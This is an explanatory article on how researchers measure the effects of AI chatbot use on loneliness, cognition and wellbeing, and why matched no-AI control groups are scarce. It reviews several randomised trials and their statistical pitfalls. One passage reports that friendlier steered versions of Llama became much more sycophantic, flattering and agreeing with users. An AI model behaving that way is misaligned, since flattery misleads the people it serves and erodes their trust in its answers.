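# Measuring what AI chatbots do to cognition and wellbeing, and why a matched group without AI is hard to find

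## What a control group is for, and what "no exposure" would mean

AI chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by 2026 roughly half of American adults, or somewhat more, used a chatbot, depending on the survey. Psychologists, education researchers and economists want to know how this affects people, such as whether pupils who rely on a chatbot learn less or whether people who confide in one become lonelier. They need a control group, whose outcomes are used to estimate what would have happened to the users without the chatbot. The obvious choice is a no-exposure control, a group that does not use AI chatbots at all during the study. Such groups are getting hard to assemble, and the people still available for them are unusual.

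### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Take one person and one outcome, say a loneliness score a year from now. Write Y(1) for the score if the person uses a chatbot during the year and Y(0) for the score if the person does not. The causal effect of chatbot use on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0)

Researchers can observe only one of the two numbers for the same person in the same year. For a user, Y(0) is missing, and more data about that user won't reveal it. Last year's score is a poor substitute because loneliness changes for many reasons in a year. Researchers therefore estimate average effects instead of individual ones, using other people's scores in place of the missing ones. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those people resemble the users as they would have been without AI.

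A hypothetical population shows how misleading the borrowing can be. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Out of 100 people, 30 are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, and the other 70 score 40. Lonely people like having something to talk to, so 60% of them use chatbots, compared with 20% of the others.

| | Use chatbots | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely (score 60) | 18 people | 12 people |
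| Not lonely (score 40) | 14 people | 56 people |
| Average score | 51.25 | 43.5 |

Anyone who surveyed this population would find the users almost eight points lonelier, and would be right. The mistake would be to add that chatbots made them so. The gap comes from selection, a difference between groups that arises from who joins them and not from the treatment. In general,

users' average − non-users' average = average effect on users + (users' average had they gone without − non-users' average)

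A survey measures only the total on the left. Here the effect is zero, so selection accounts for all 7.7 points. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. One SD in this population is about 9.2 points, so selection alone produces a gap of 0.84 SD. That is large compared with the 0.3 SD effect that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sized their trial of ChatGPT users to detect in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

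According to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), most children say they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious, and how they use them is associated with their mental health. A child who opens a chatbot because they feel lonely would contribute to that association even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The association is compatible with harm, benefit or no effect.

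### Three ways to supply the missing number

Randomisation is the cleanest way to form comparable groups. Researchers assign each person to use the chatbot or go without it by coin toss. About 30% of each group will then be lonely, both groups will average 46, and the difference will be zero, which is correct. Randomisation also balances traits that nobody thought to measure, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. However, every participant has to accept either assignment, and withholding the chatbot raises an ethical problem where it might serve as a treatment.

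When researchers can't assign people at random to use a chatbot or not, they may turn to matching, which means comparing each user with non-users who look similar. In the example, lonely users and lonely non-users both score 60, so the gap disappears. But this only works if the researchers know accurately who was lonely before the chatbot arrived. If the questionnaire puts one person in five in the wrong category, users still score 5.8 points lonelier on average than non-users in the same category, which is three quarters of the original gap. Matching also fails if every lonely person uses a chatbot, because then a survey of any size would have no lonely non-users to compare them with.

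Difference-in-differences makes use of time instead. Researchers measure both groups before and after one of them takes up chatbots, and calculate

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Nobody's loneliness changes in the example, so the result is (51.25 − 51.25) − (43.5 − 43.5) = 0. The constant gap between the groups cancels out, including any part of it with unmeasured causes. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed alike without the treatment. Nobody can observe whether this is true, because the users did have chatbots. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods, which is useful but cannot detect a shock that arrives at the same time as the chatbot.

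Such shocks are plausible. Suppose 20% of the people who take up a chatbot this year, but only 5% of those who don't, have just been through a break-up or bereavement that raised their score from 40 to 60. The first group's average would rise by 4 points and the second's by 1, so the formula would show 3 points of harm even though the chatbot caused none. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* reports that in parts of China many children live apart from parents who have migrated for work, and that these children's achievement drops sharply. If some of them also turn to AI when a parent leaves, a comparison over time will mix up the effect of the parent's absence with the effect of AI.

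### After the coin toss

Randomisation makes the groups alike only at the start. If more people then leave one group than the other, which researchers call differential attrition, selection bias returns. In the trial above, each group averages 46. If half of the lonely people in the no-chatbot group quit because they miss the company, the remaining members average 43.5. The chatbot group still averages 46, so going without chatbots appears to lower loneliness by 2.5 points.

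Zhao and colleagues had to deal with uneven dropout. They asked one group of ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and a comparison group to do so for a single day. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, against 74.3% in the one-day group. A difference of nearly 12 points does not invalidate a trial, but the result then rests partly on a statistical model of the people who left. The model assumes that, among participants with the same recorded data, dropping out was unrelated to the answers they would have given.

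Other participants stay in the trial but don't follow its instructions. Among those who finished this trial, compliance (the degree to which people follow their group's instructions) was 81% in the two-week group and 92% in the one-day group. Analyzing only the people who abstained can bias the comparison, because those who break a no-chatbot rule are probably the ones who rely on chatbots most. If 60% of the lonely participants and 20% of the others break the rule, those who follow it average 43.5, and a chatbot with no effect again appears to lower scores by 2.5 points.

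Researchers therefore usually analyse people as assigned, whatever they actually did. This keeps the groups as the coin toss formed them and gives 46 against 46, but the rule-breakers dilute any real effect. Suppose giving up chatbots lowered loneliness by 5 points and 80% of the group gave them up, while everyone in the other group carried on. The difference between the groups as assigned would be 4 points. Researchers can divide by the share who complied, 4 ÷ 0.8, and get the 5 points back, so long as the instruction to abstain had no effect on those who ignored it. A school deciding whether to tell its pupils to stop needs the 4-point figure, because some of its pupils will ignore the instruction too, while a psychologist who wants to know what abstaining does to the people who manage it needs the 5-point figure.

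Perfect compliance does not prevent spillover, which is the effect of some people's AI use on others who do not use it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some participants who had given up AI asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. Conversely, someone whose friends have all taken up chatbots hears from them less. If chatbots made users 5 points lonelier and, by reducing these conversations, made non-users 2 points lonelier, a comparison of the two groups would show a difference of only 3 points. Randomising, matching and measuring over time all share this weakness, because each relies on non-users to show what life without chatbots is like. Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole schools or villages together, so that most contact stays within one group. But chatbots are already in use almost everywhere, so it is hard to think of a group unaffected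 by other people's use.

### Four questions that sound like one

"What does using chatbots do to people?" can mean at least four things:

- First use against never using. What happens to people who take up chatbots, compared with similar people who go without?
- More use against less. Among people who already use chatbots, what does an extra half hour a day do?
- One kind of chatbot against another. Does a companion character affect people differently from a general assistant, or a voice from text?
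- Stopping against continuing. What changes for existing users who give chatbots up? A trial of this is a deactivation experiment: it randomly assigns existing users to stop using a service for a time.

Of the four questions, only the one comparing first use with never using strictly needs a no-exposure control. The other three are therefore much easier to study, but it is easy to mistake an answer to one of them for an answer to the question about first use.

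Different comparisons can give different results for the same effect. Suppose that starting to use a chatbot permanently lowers a pupil's writing score by five points in the first month, and that further use makes no difference. A trial of new users against never-users would detect the loss. Comparing heavy with light users, or one chatbot with another, would show no effect. A deactivation experiment would also show none, because the lost skill does not come back. All three null results would be correct, even though every pupil who had ever used a chatbot would be five points worse off. If the loss instead grew with every hour of use, heavy and light users would differ, and if it disappeared within days of stopping, a deactivation experiment would detect it.

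Stopping has effects of its own. Somebody who gives up a chatbot after two years has routines to rebuild, and may feel irritation or relief that a person who never started would not. Zhao and colleagues note that trials which introduce people to AI can only measure effects on new adopters. They expect such trials to become harder as non-users become scarcer, and deactivation experiments to become more necessary. That forecast seems right, but deactivation experiments measure the effects of stopping. Many users are no longer new adopters. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), a survey of 2,000 British adults in December 2025 found that most users of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had been using them for more than a year.

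Selection also affects comparisons among users, unless researchers assign the use. In the same British survey, women were more likely than men to use these tools for emotional support, and men were more likely to want practical help, so comparing emotional with practical use partly means comparing women with men.

### Who is still unexposed

The most detailed recent figures for American adults come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. An Ipsos (2026) poll published in April found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% had done so in May, up from 52% in early 2025. Differences in wording and sampling must explain much of the gap between Pew's 49% and this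 65%, because weekly users can hardly outnumber all users. A rise of 16 points in three months would also be far out of line with the 13 points that Rainie and Anderson measured over more than a year.

Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew had already found a higher share using it daily in February, so the rise is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

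Teenagers who don't use AI are already a minority. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the latest count, surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 77% of the teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36% of nine-year-olds had tried one, and 73% of children had by 13. An earlier Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers, covered in Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, found that 64% had ever used a chatbot. The 77% may understate exposure because it covers only free time. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, and a pupil who uses one only for schoolwork could count as a non-user in a survey about leisure.

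People can also get AI answers without using a chatbot. Google and Microsoft's Bing now show AI summaries above their search results, and both companies have built assistants into their email and office programs. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read AI search summaries, 30% did not and 10% were unsure. Only 49% used chatbots, so even if every chatbot user also read the summaries, at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot. That is more than a fifth of the people a researcher would have counted as non-users.

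*Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by August, 77% of respondents came across the summaries at least sometimes, and 59% did so often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Only 4% said they never saw one, and another 4% did not use search engines. The World Bank article goes further, claiming that anyone with a smartphone is already using AI through search. That is too strong if using AI means reading the summaries, since 30% said in February that they did not read them. But a researcher who wanted people with no contact at all would have very few to choose from.

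How much this matters depends on the outcome being studied. An AI search summary about boiling an egg hardly counts as exposure in a study of companionship, but in a study of whether people remember what they look up, such summaries may be the exposure of interest. A control group that gives up ChatGPT but keeps using Google still sees them. Software that blocks chatbots by web address will not remove these summaries unless it also blocks the search engine.

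Exposure also changes during a study. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. At that rate, about a quarter of the non-users recruited as a control group in April would have started using AI on their own by November.

The remaining non-users differ from users in ways that affect almost any outcome a researcher might choose. The clearest difference is age. In Pew's February figures, 77% of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults, but hardly differs between men and women. In the NORC data, half of people whose education ended at high school use AI in their personal lives, compared with 78% of those with a bachelor's degree. Selection can therefore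 make chatbots look either harmful or beneficial. Users may seem lonelier than non-users because lonely people seek out chatbots, and may do better on tests because graduates are more likely to use them.

Surveys at least record age, income and education, but attitudes are harder to match on. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of non-users named lack of interest as a major reason, 54% named worries about their personal information and 45% named distrust of the answers. Only 29% gave not knowing how as a major reason. In NORC's November survey, 20% of never-users had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 80% of daily users, and 65% of never-users expected AI to make society worse, compared with 31% of daily users. A researcher could try to match on trust, but NORC suggests that trust may itself grow with use. If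 so, matching on trust measured after people have started using chatbots would remove part of any effect the chatbots had on users' attitudes.

Non-users are hard to recruit for a trial of first use because most don't expect to start using chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, 16% thought they were somewhat likely to, and 5% extremely or very likely. The last two groups make up about 11% of American adults, and they are the natural pool for a trial that randomly assigns who starts. The other non-users would abstain more reliably, but few are likely to join a trial that might assign them a chatbot.

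## The OpenAI and MIT trial of 2025: four weeks of ChatGPT with no group left without it

Researchers who cannot find enough willing non-users can give everyone a chatbot and randomly assign which kind each person gets. Three large trials published in 2025 did this. They compared different ways of using a chatbot, but none had a control group that went without one.

### Nine ways of talking to ChatGPT

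In the best known of the three, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. They paid $100 to everyone who finished. The 981 people in the final analysis exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three modes and three types of conversation. People either typed, spoke to a voice instructed to be formal and efficient, or spoke to a voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". Within each mode, a third of the people could talk about anything, a third received impersonal prompts, such as asking for ideas to reduce waste at home, and a third received prompts about their own experiences and feelings. Everyone had to spend at least five minutes a day on the task and could continue for as long as they liked.

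The researchers tracked four outcomes with weekly questionnaires:

- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4
- socialisation, meaning how many relatives and friends people saw or could confide in, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, such as losing sleep over the chatbot or hiding how much they used it, from 1 to 5

For dependence and problematic use, the starting score came from the end of the first week, so any change during that week is invisible.

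The researchers called the text group their control condition. The term is fair for comparing voice with text, but people in this group used ChatGPT every day, like everyone else in the trial.

Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The rest dropped out or failed to meet the requirements, including 644 who missed too many daily tasks, 535 who missed the first or last survey and 101 who used the chatbot too little. These losses came after participants were randomly assigned, so the random assignment no longer guarantees that the nine groups are comparable. By excluding people who hardly used ChatGPT, the researchers also removed the participants who came closest to going without it.

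### What the random draw showed

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Over the month, each voice group scored 0.02 points lower on the four-point loneliness scale than people who typed, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of 0.02. A true difference much larger than 0.06 points is therefore unlikely. The differences between types of conversation were about as small.

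In OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) gave a more favourable account of voice, reporting that the trial had linked it to better emotional wellbeing among people with equal usage time. According to the revised abstract of the trial's main paper, however, the researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The paper's discussion section still contains the claim that the mode of interaction "significantly affects psychosocial outcomes".

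Both claims can come from the same data because the researchers fitted two statistical models. The first accounted for each person answering the same questions each week, and found no significant differences. The second found several, but appears to have treated each person's five surveys as if they came from five different people. Its published results list 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of data points minus the number of quantities estimated. With 981 people counted five times each and nine quantities estimated, that number is exactly 981 × 5 − 9.

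Counting everyone five times makes the estimates look √5, or about 2.2, times as precise as they are. After a correction for this, the apparent benefit of voice for loneliness is well within what chance could produce. The engaging voice would keep a small advantage on emotional dependence, 0.11 points on a five-point scale, and perhaps one on problematic use. But the model includes 16 such comparisons, and chance alone produces a significant result in about one of every 20.

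Both models also compare modes at equal usage time, which undoes part of the randomization. People in the engaging-voice groups used ChatGPT for nearly two minutes a day longer than those who typed. Someone who typed for ten minutes was therefore a heavier user relative to their group than someone who talked for ten minutes, and was probably keener on chatbots or more in need of company.

### Nobody assigned the minutes

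Participants who used ChatGPT more did slightly worse on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those whose daily use was one standard deviation (SD) above average scored about 0.03 points higher on loneliness, or roughly 0.04 SD. Heavier users also reported slightly less contact with other people and slightly more dependence and problematic use.

The trial randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT and, for most of them, what they talked about. But participants chose how long to continue beyond the required five minutes, so any link between time spent and loneliness is not randomised evidence. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this does not account for events during the month, such as a break-up that leaves someone both lonelier and with more time to chat.

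The assigned modes provide a weak test of whether spending more time with ChatGPT caused harm. The engaging voice raised daily use by nearly two minutes without making people detectably lonelier. This counts slightly against a harmful effect of time, but the voice might have had benefits that offset the harm, the researchers had to estimate how long people spent typing, and an effect as small as the correlation would be hard to detect.

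People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the month slightly lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. The data don't show that heavier use caused the difference, because participants chose how much to use it. Reports of the trial can easily blur this distinction between assigned and chosen use. The researchers themselves wrote that extended daily interactions "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes", which is a claim about effects. A headline saying that ChatGPT makes heavy users lonely would go further, and readers would trust it more because the study was a randomised trial.

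Phang and colleagues also studied use outside the trial. They ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional content, and they collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared "power users", each of whom had on some day been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, with "control users", a random sample of people who used the same voice mode. The comparison was therefore between heavier and more typical use. The two groups gave broadly similar survey answers, although power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversation.

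The platform data and the trial show how much selection can distort a comparison. On the platform, most signs of emotional content appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, where people were randomly assigned to type or speak, the typed conversations were more emotional. The most likely reason is that people on the platform choose to type when they have work to do and to speak when they want to chat. An analyst with only the platform data might have concluded that speaking to a chatbot makes conversations more emotional.

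### A month of change with nothing to compare it with

Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, by about 0.02 points a week, and so did socialisation. Either change might have happened without ChatGPT, so these results don't show that it comforted people or drew them away from their friends. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of AI from those of the time of year, such as holidays, because no group went without a chatbot. People who join a study when they are unusually lonely also tend to be less lonely a month later.

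Without a group that did not use ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely. Loneliness fell by 0.08 points over the month. If it would have fallen by 0.20 points without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT raised it by 0.12 points. If it would have risen by 0.12 points, then ChatGPT lowered it by 0.20 points.

A tenth group that went without chatbots would have added only about $11,000 in payments, assuming it had about 109 people, the average size of the other groups. But according to Shi and colleagues, 47% of the participants already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week. Many members of a tenth group would therefore have had to give up something they were used to, as participants later did in the two-week abstention trial.

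### What the same trial says about preferences

In August 2026 Shi and colleagues published a further analysis of the trial. Before and after the 28 days, participants had said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. They could say yes to both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

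Taken alone, these changes have the same weakness as the fall in loneliness, because people's opinions of AI might have shifted that month anyway. The random assignment of topics provides better evidence:

| Type of conversation | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

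Everyone in the table used ChatGPT daily through the same four weeks, so the passage of time cannot explain why the groups changed differently. Something about the conversations probably caused the difference. After adjusting for initial preferences, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group.

In the table, the personal group started more than 11 points above the non-personal group, although people were assigned to the groups at random. With roughly 327 people in each, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Dropout and exclusions after assignment could have produced it if, for example, people who disliked confiding in a machine were more likely to give up on the personal prompts. Adjusting for initial preferences reduces the problem but cannot correct for everything else that distinguishes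 those who stayed. The outcome is also a stated preference, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom people confided in afterwards.

The same paper includes two shorter experiments in which some participants went without AI, but only for five minutes. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

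People rated the AI conversation above the human one only if they had wanted an AI. Participants in every trial in this section talked to a chatbot because researchers asked and paid them to, so the effect on people who seek one out may be different.

### A randomised dose of friendliness

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran the other two trials. One of them, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted to be the user's friend. At its friendliest, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, described experiences it could not have had and showed an interest in the user.

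They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Adding the vector once made the replies warm and personal, and subtracting it once made them cold and formal. Each participant got one of five settings from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. This let the researchers adjust the chatbot's behavior in even steps, and tests showed that users could not easily override the setting through conversation.

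In the main part of the trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and, separately, to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 90% stayed to the end, with no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

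Liking and attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Averaged over the month, sadness at the end of each week's conversations was 6 points higher with the friendly versions, and people placed them 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Yet emotional health was the same with friendly and cold versions (difference 0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health was the same within the margin of error.

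These results can help a company decide how warm its chatbot should be. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and estimated that the typical 2025 release was about as friendly as Llama at a setting of 0.28, not far below the setting that produced the most attachment. However, their tests showed that friendlier settings also made Llama much more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree, so sycophancy may explain some of the effects.

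The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because these people wanted the chatbot more as the weeks passed while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. For emotional conversations with a friendly version, compared with political conversations with a cold one, the estimate was one extra person in every 11. Both estimates compare one kind of chatbot use with another, not with using no chatbot, so they leave out any dependency that the cold versions may also have created.

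### Did emotional conversation do harm?

The subject of conversation did affect wellbeing. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11. This difference is small, a fifth of the effect that the two-week abstention trial was designed to detect. It could mean that emotional conversation made people feel worse or that political conversation made them feel better.

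To separate these, Kirk and colleagues used another 1,506 people, who had a single session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey a month later. The people who had discussed politics daily were 0.09 SD better off than this group, while those who had discussed emotional matters were no different. They suggest that emotional conversation with AI may therefore mean missing out on a benefit rather than suffering a direct harm.

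The evidence for this is much weaker than for the 0.06 SD difference. Participants were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them, although both groups came from the same recruitment pool. The interval given for the 0.09 SD estimate runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred on the estimate, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. Being paid to talk about politics every weekday also gave the month-long group a daily task and a regular reason to think about public affairs, which the single-session group lacked. Either might lift people's mood without any AI.

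The single-session group was not a no-exposure control either. Its members had used the chatbot once, and the month of "no AI contact" that followed presumably means no contact with the study's chatbot. A third of the daily group had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial, and most of those had used general assistants such as ChatGPT. The single-session group probably included many similar people, who could keep using their own chatbots throughout the month.

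### Personal advice compared with talk about hobbies

The institute's other trial looked at what people do with a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models behind ChatGPT. In eight of nine groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether GPT-4o had instructions to emphasise safety, whether it had instructions to give concrete advice, and whether it had access to personal information about the user. The ninth group, the control group, talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests.

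Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because GPT-4o gave advice about hobbies too. Discussing a personal problem therefore added 16 points. Access to personal information raised the share slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected.

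The advice brought no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on wellbeing than the control group, by 0.09 on a combined scale. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, well within the margin of error. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, and people who are ready to change their lives may both act on suggestions and feel better anyway.

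The full title of the paper adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being", but the comparison cannot show that. If 20 minutes with GPT-4o had helped both groups equally, or harmed both equally, the difference between them would still have been zero. Luettgau and colleagues found that wellbeing rose after the chats and had returned roughly to its starting level by the follow-up, but they had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell what would have happened anyway over the same weeks of July. They are more exact in the abstract, where they write that the advice had no additional benefit over casual conversation. Even this narrower finding applies to a chatbot with an extra safety filter, which replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them.

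### Choosing between chatbots and choosing whether to use one

The table below separates what the random draws decided in the three trials from what they did not.

| Trial | Randomly assigned | What the comparison group did | Not randomly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT | Text or one of two voices; type of conversation | Used ChatGPT in another mode or for another type of conversation | Minutes of use beyond five a day |
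| Kirk and colleagues | Friendliness; subject; memory | Used a colder version, talked politics with the chatbot or used one without memory | One session or a month of them |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Problem or hobby; style of advice | Talked to GPT-4o about hobbies | Whether to follow the advice |

Let Y(A) and Y(B) be a person's wellbeing with chatbot A or chatbot B, and Y(0), as before, the outcome without one. The effect of using chatbot A at all is then

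Y(A) − Y(0) = [Y(A) − Y(B)] + [Y(B) − Y(0)]

The three trials estimate averages of the first bracket. That is enough for a company choosing between two designs, or for a regulator considering a limit on how much a chatbot may behave like a friend, because people will use some chatbot in both cases. A parent deciding whether a child should have a chatbot also needs the second bracket. The difference between A and B would be the same whether the second bracket was a large harm or a large benefit.

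Researchers could get closer to a comparison with no use by randomly assigning people to 5, 15 or 30 minutes a day and extending the resulting line back to zero. The OpenAI and MIT researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Extending the line works only if it stays straight below 5 minutes, where there would be no data, and it would miss any effect of starting to use a chatbot at all. The curves that Kirk and colleagues measured were far from straight, with attachment rising and then falling as friendliness increased. Their friendliness setting of 0 cannot stand in for abstention either, because participants at that setting still talked to an ordinary chatbot every weekday.

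## Companion and therapy chatbots: trials against word games, a journal or a waiting list

Several trials come closer to measuring the effect of using a chatbot at all, because the researchers gave one to only some of the participants. The rest still had to spend the time somehow. An active control gives them another activity, such as word games or journaling. A waiting-list control gives them nothing for now and promises them the chatbot after the study. If Y(W) is a person's score under the control condition, such a trial estimates the average of

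Y(chatbot) − Y(W) = [Y(chatbot) − Y(0)] − [Y(W) − Y(0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the chatbot, and the second is the effect of the control condition. The chatbot will look worse than it is if word games cheer people up, and better than it is if being on a waiting list discourages them.

### Replika against the crossword

Replika is an app whose chatbot acts as a friend or partner. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or to play New York Times word games (Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword). Both groups did their task for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days.

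The word games resemble Replika in most ways, but they don't offer companionship. Both involve typing alone on a device, in an app that offers rewards and advertises a subscription. All participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots of their sessions, and Guingrich interviewed each of them at the start and the end. The two groups therefore had similar routines and attention from the researchers, so neither factor could easily explain a difference between the groups. Both groups averaged 6.6 days of activity a week, and 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

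The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health scale, which covers satisfaction with relationships and a sense of belonging. They also did not differ in how much they thought their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the analysis did not use people's starting scores, the 95% interval for the difference in loneliness would have run from about −0.3 to 0.3 SD even if both groups had ended with the same average.

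One difference was that after a week, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was similar after two weeks and had gone by the end. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise associated with the chatbot, but it could equally be a fall associated with the games, if a daily puzzle takes people's minds off wanting company. A third group with no daily task could have shown which explanation was right.

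Guingrich and Graziano focus more on the results within the Replika group. People who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52). They suggest that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which then increases its effect on them, and that this "may be cause for concern". However, the people who saw Replika as humanlike mostly said that it had helped, and their scores for social health were no different. The researchers also did not control how humanlike Replika seemed to each person, so the correlation does not establish cause. In the control group, some players attributed thoughts and feelings to their word games, and they also reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33). Part of the pattern may therefore come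 from people who give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. This is evidence that Replika was less habit-forming than Wordle for people whom researchers had paid to try it. It is weaker evidence that Replika is not habit-forming, because Wordle releases a new puzzle every day, which makes it especially easy to turn into a habit.

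### A stranger, a chatbot or one sentence a day

A trial at the University of British Columbia had two control groups, so its results show directly how much the choice matters. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-semester student, whom the researchers had picked at random. Some texted "Sam", a chatbot with instructions to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Everyone completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15. The changes in loneliness come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*:

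| Daily task | Change in loneliness after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Texting a fellow student | about −9% |
| Texting the chatbot | about −2% |
| Writing one sentence in a journal | about −2% |

If the researchers had tested Sam alone, they would have seen a small fall in loneliness and might have credited the chatbot with it. Sam made no difference compared with the journal and was clearly worse than the other student. All three findings draw on the same students' conversations with Sam, but only the last one made the headline. UBC cautions that the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier.

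Writing a sentence a day is such a small task that the journal group probably shows roughly what would have happened without any intervention. The 2% fall in loneliness may have come from new students settling in. Loneliness also fell over an autumn term among American students on the waiting list in the Flourish trial, described below.

These percentages are hard to compare with those from other trials. Both this trial and the Replika trial used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which researchers score each answer either from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4. If a group's average on the 20-question version drops from 40 to 36.4 points with 1-to-4 scoring, it has improved by 9%. With 0-to-3 scoring, the same answers average 20 and 16.4 points, an improvement of 18%.

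The human partners had advantages besides being human. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the paired students met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with a possible new friend, and texting an anonymous stranger in another city might have helped less.

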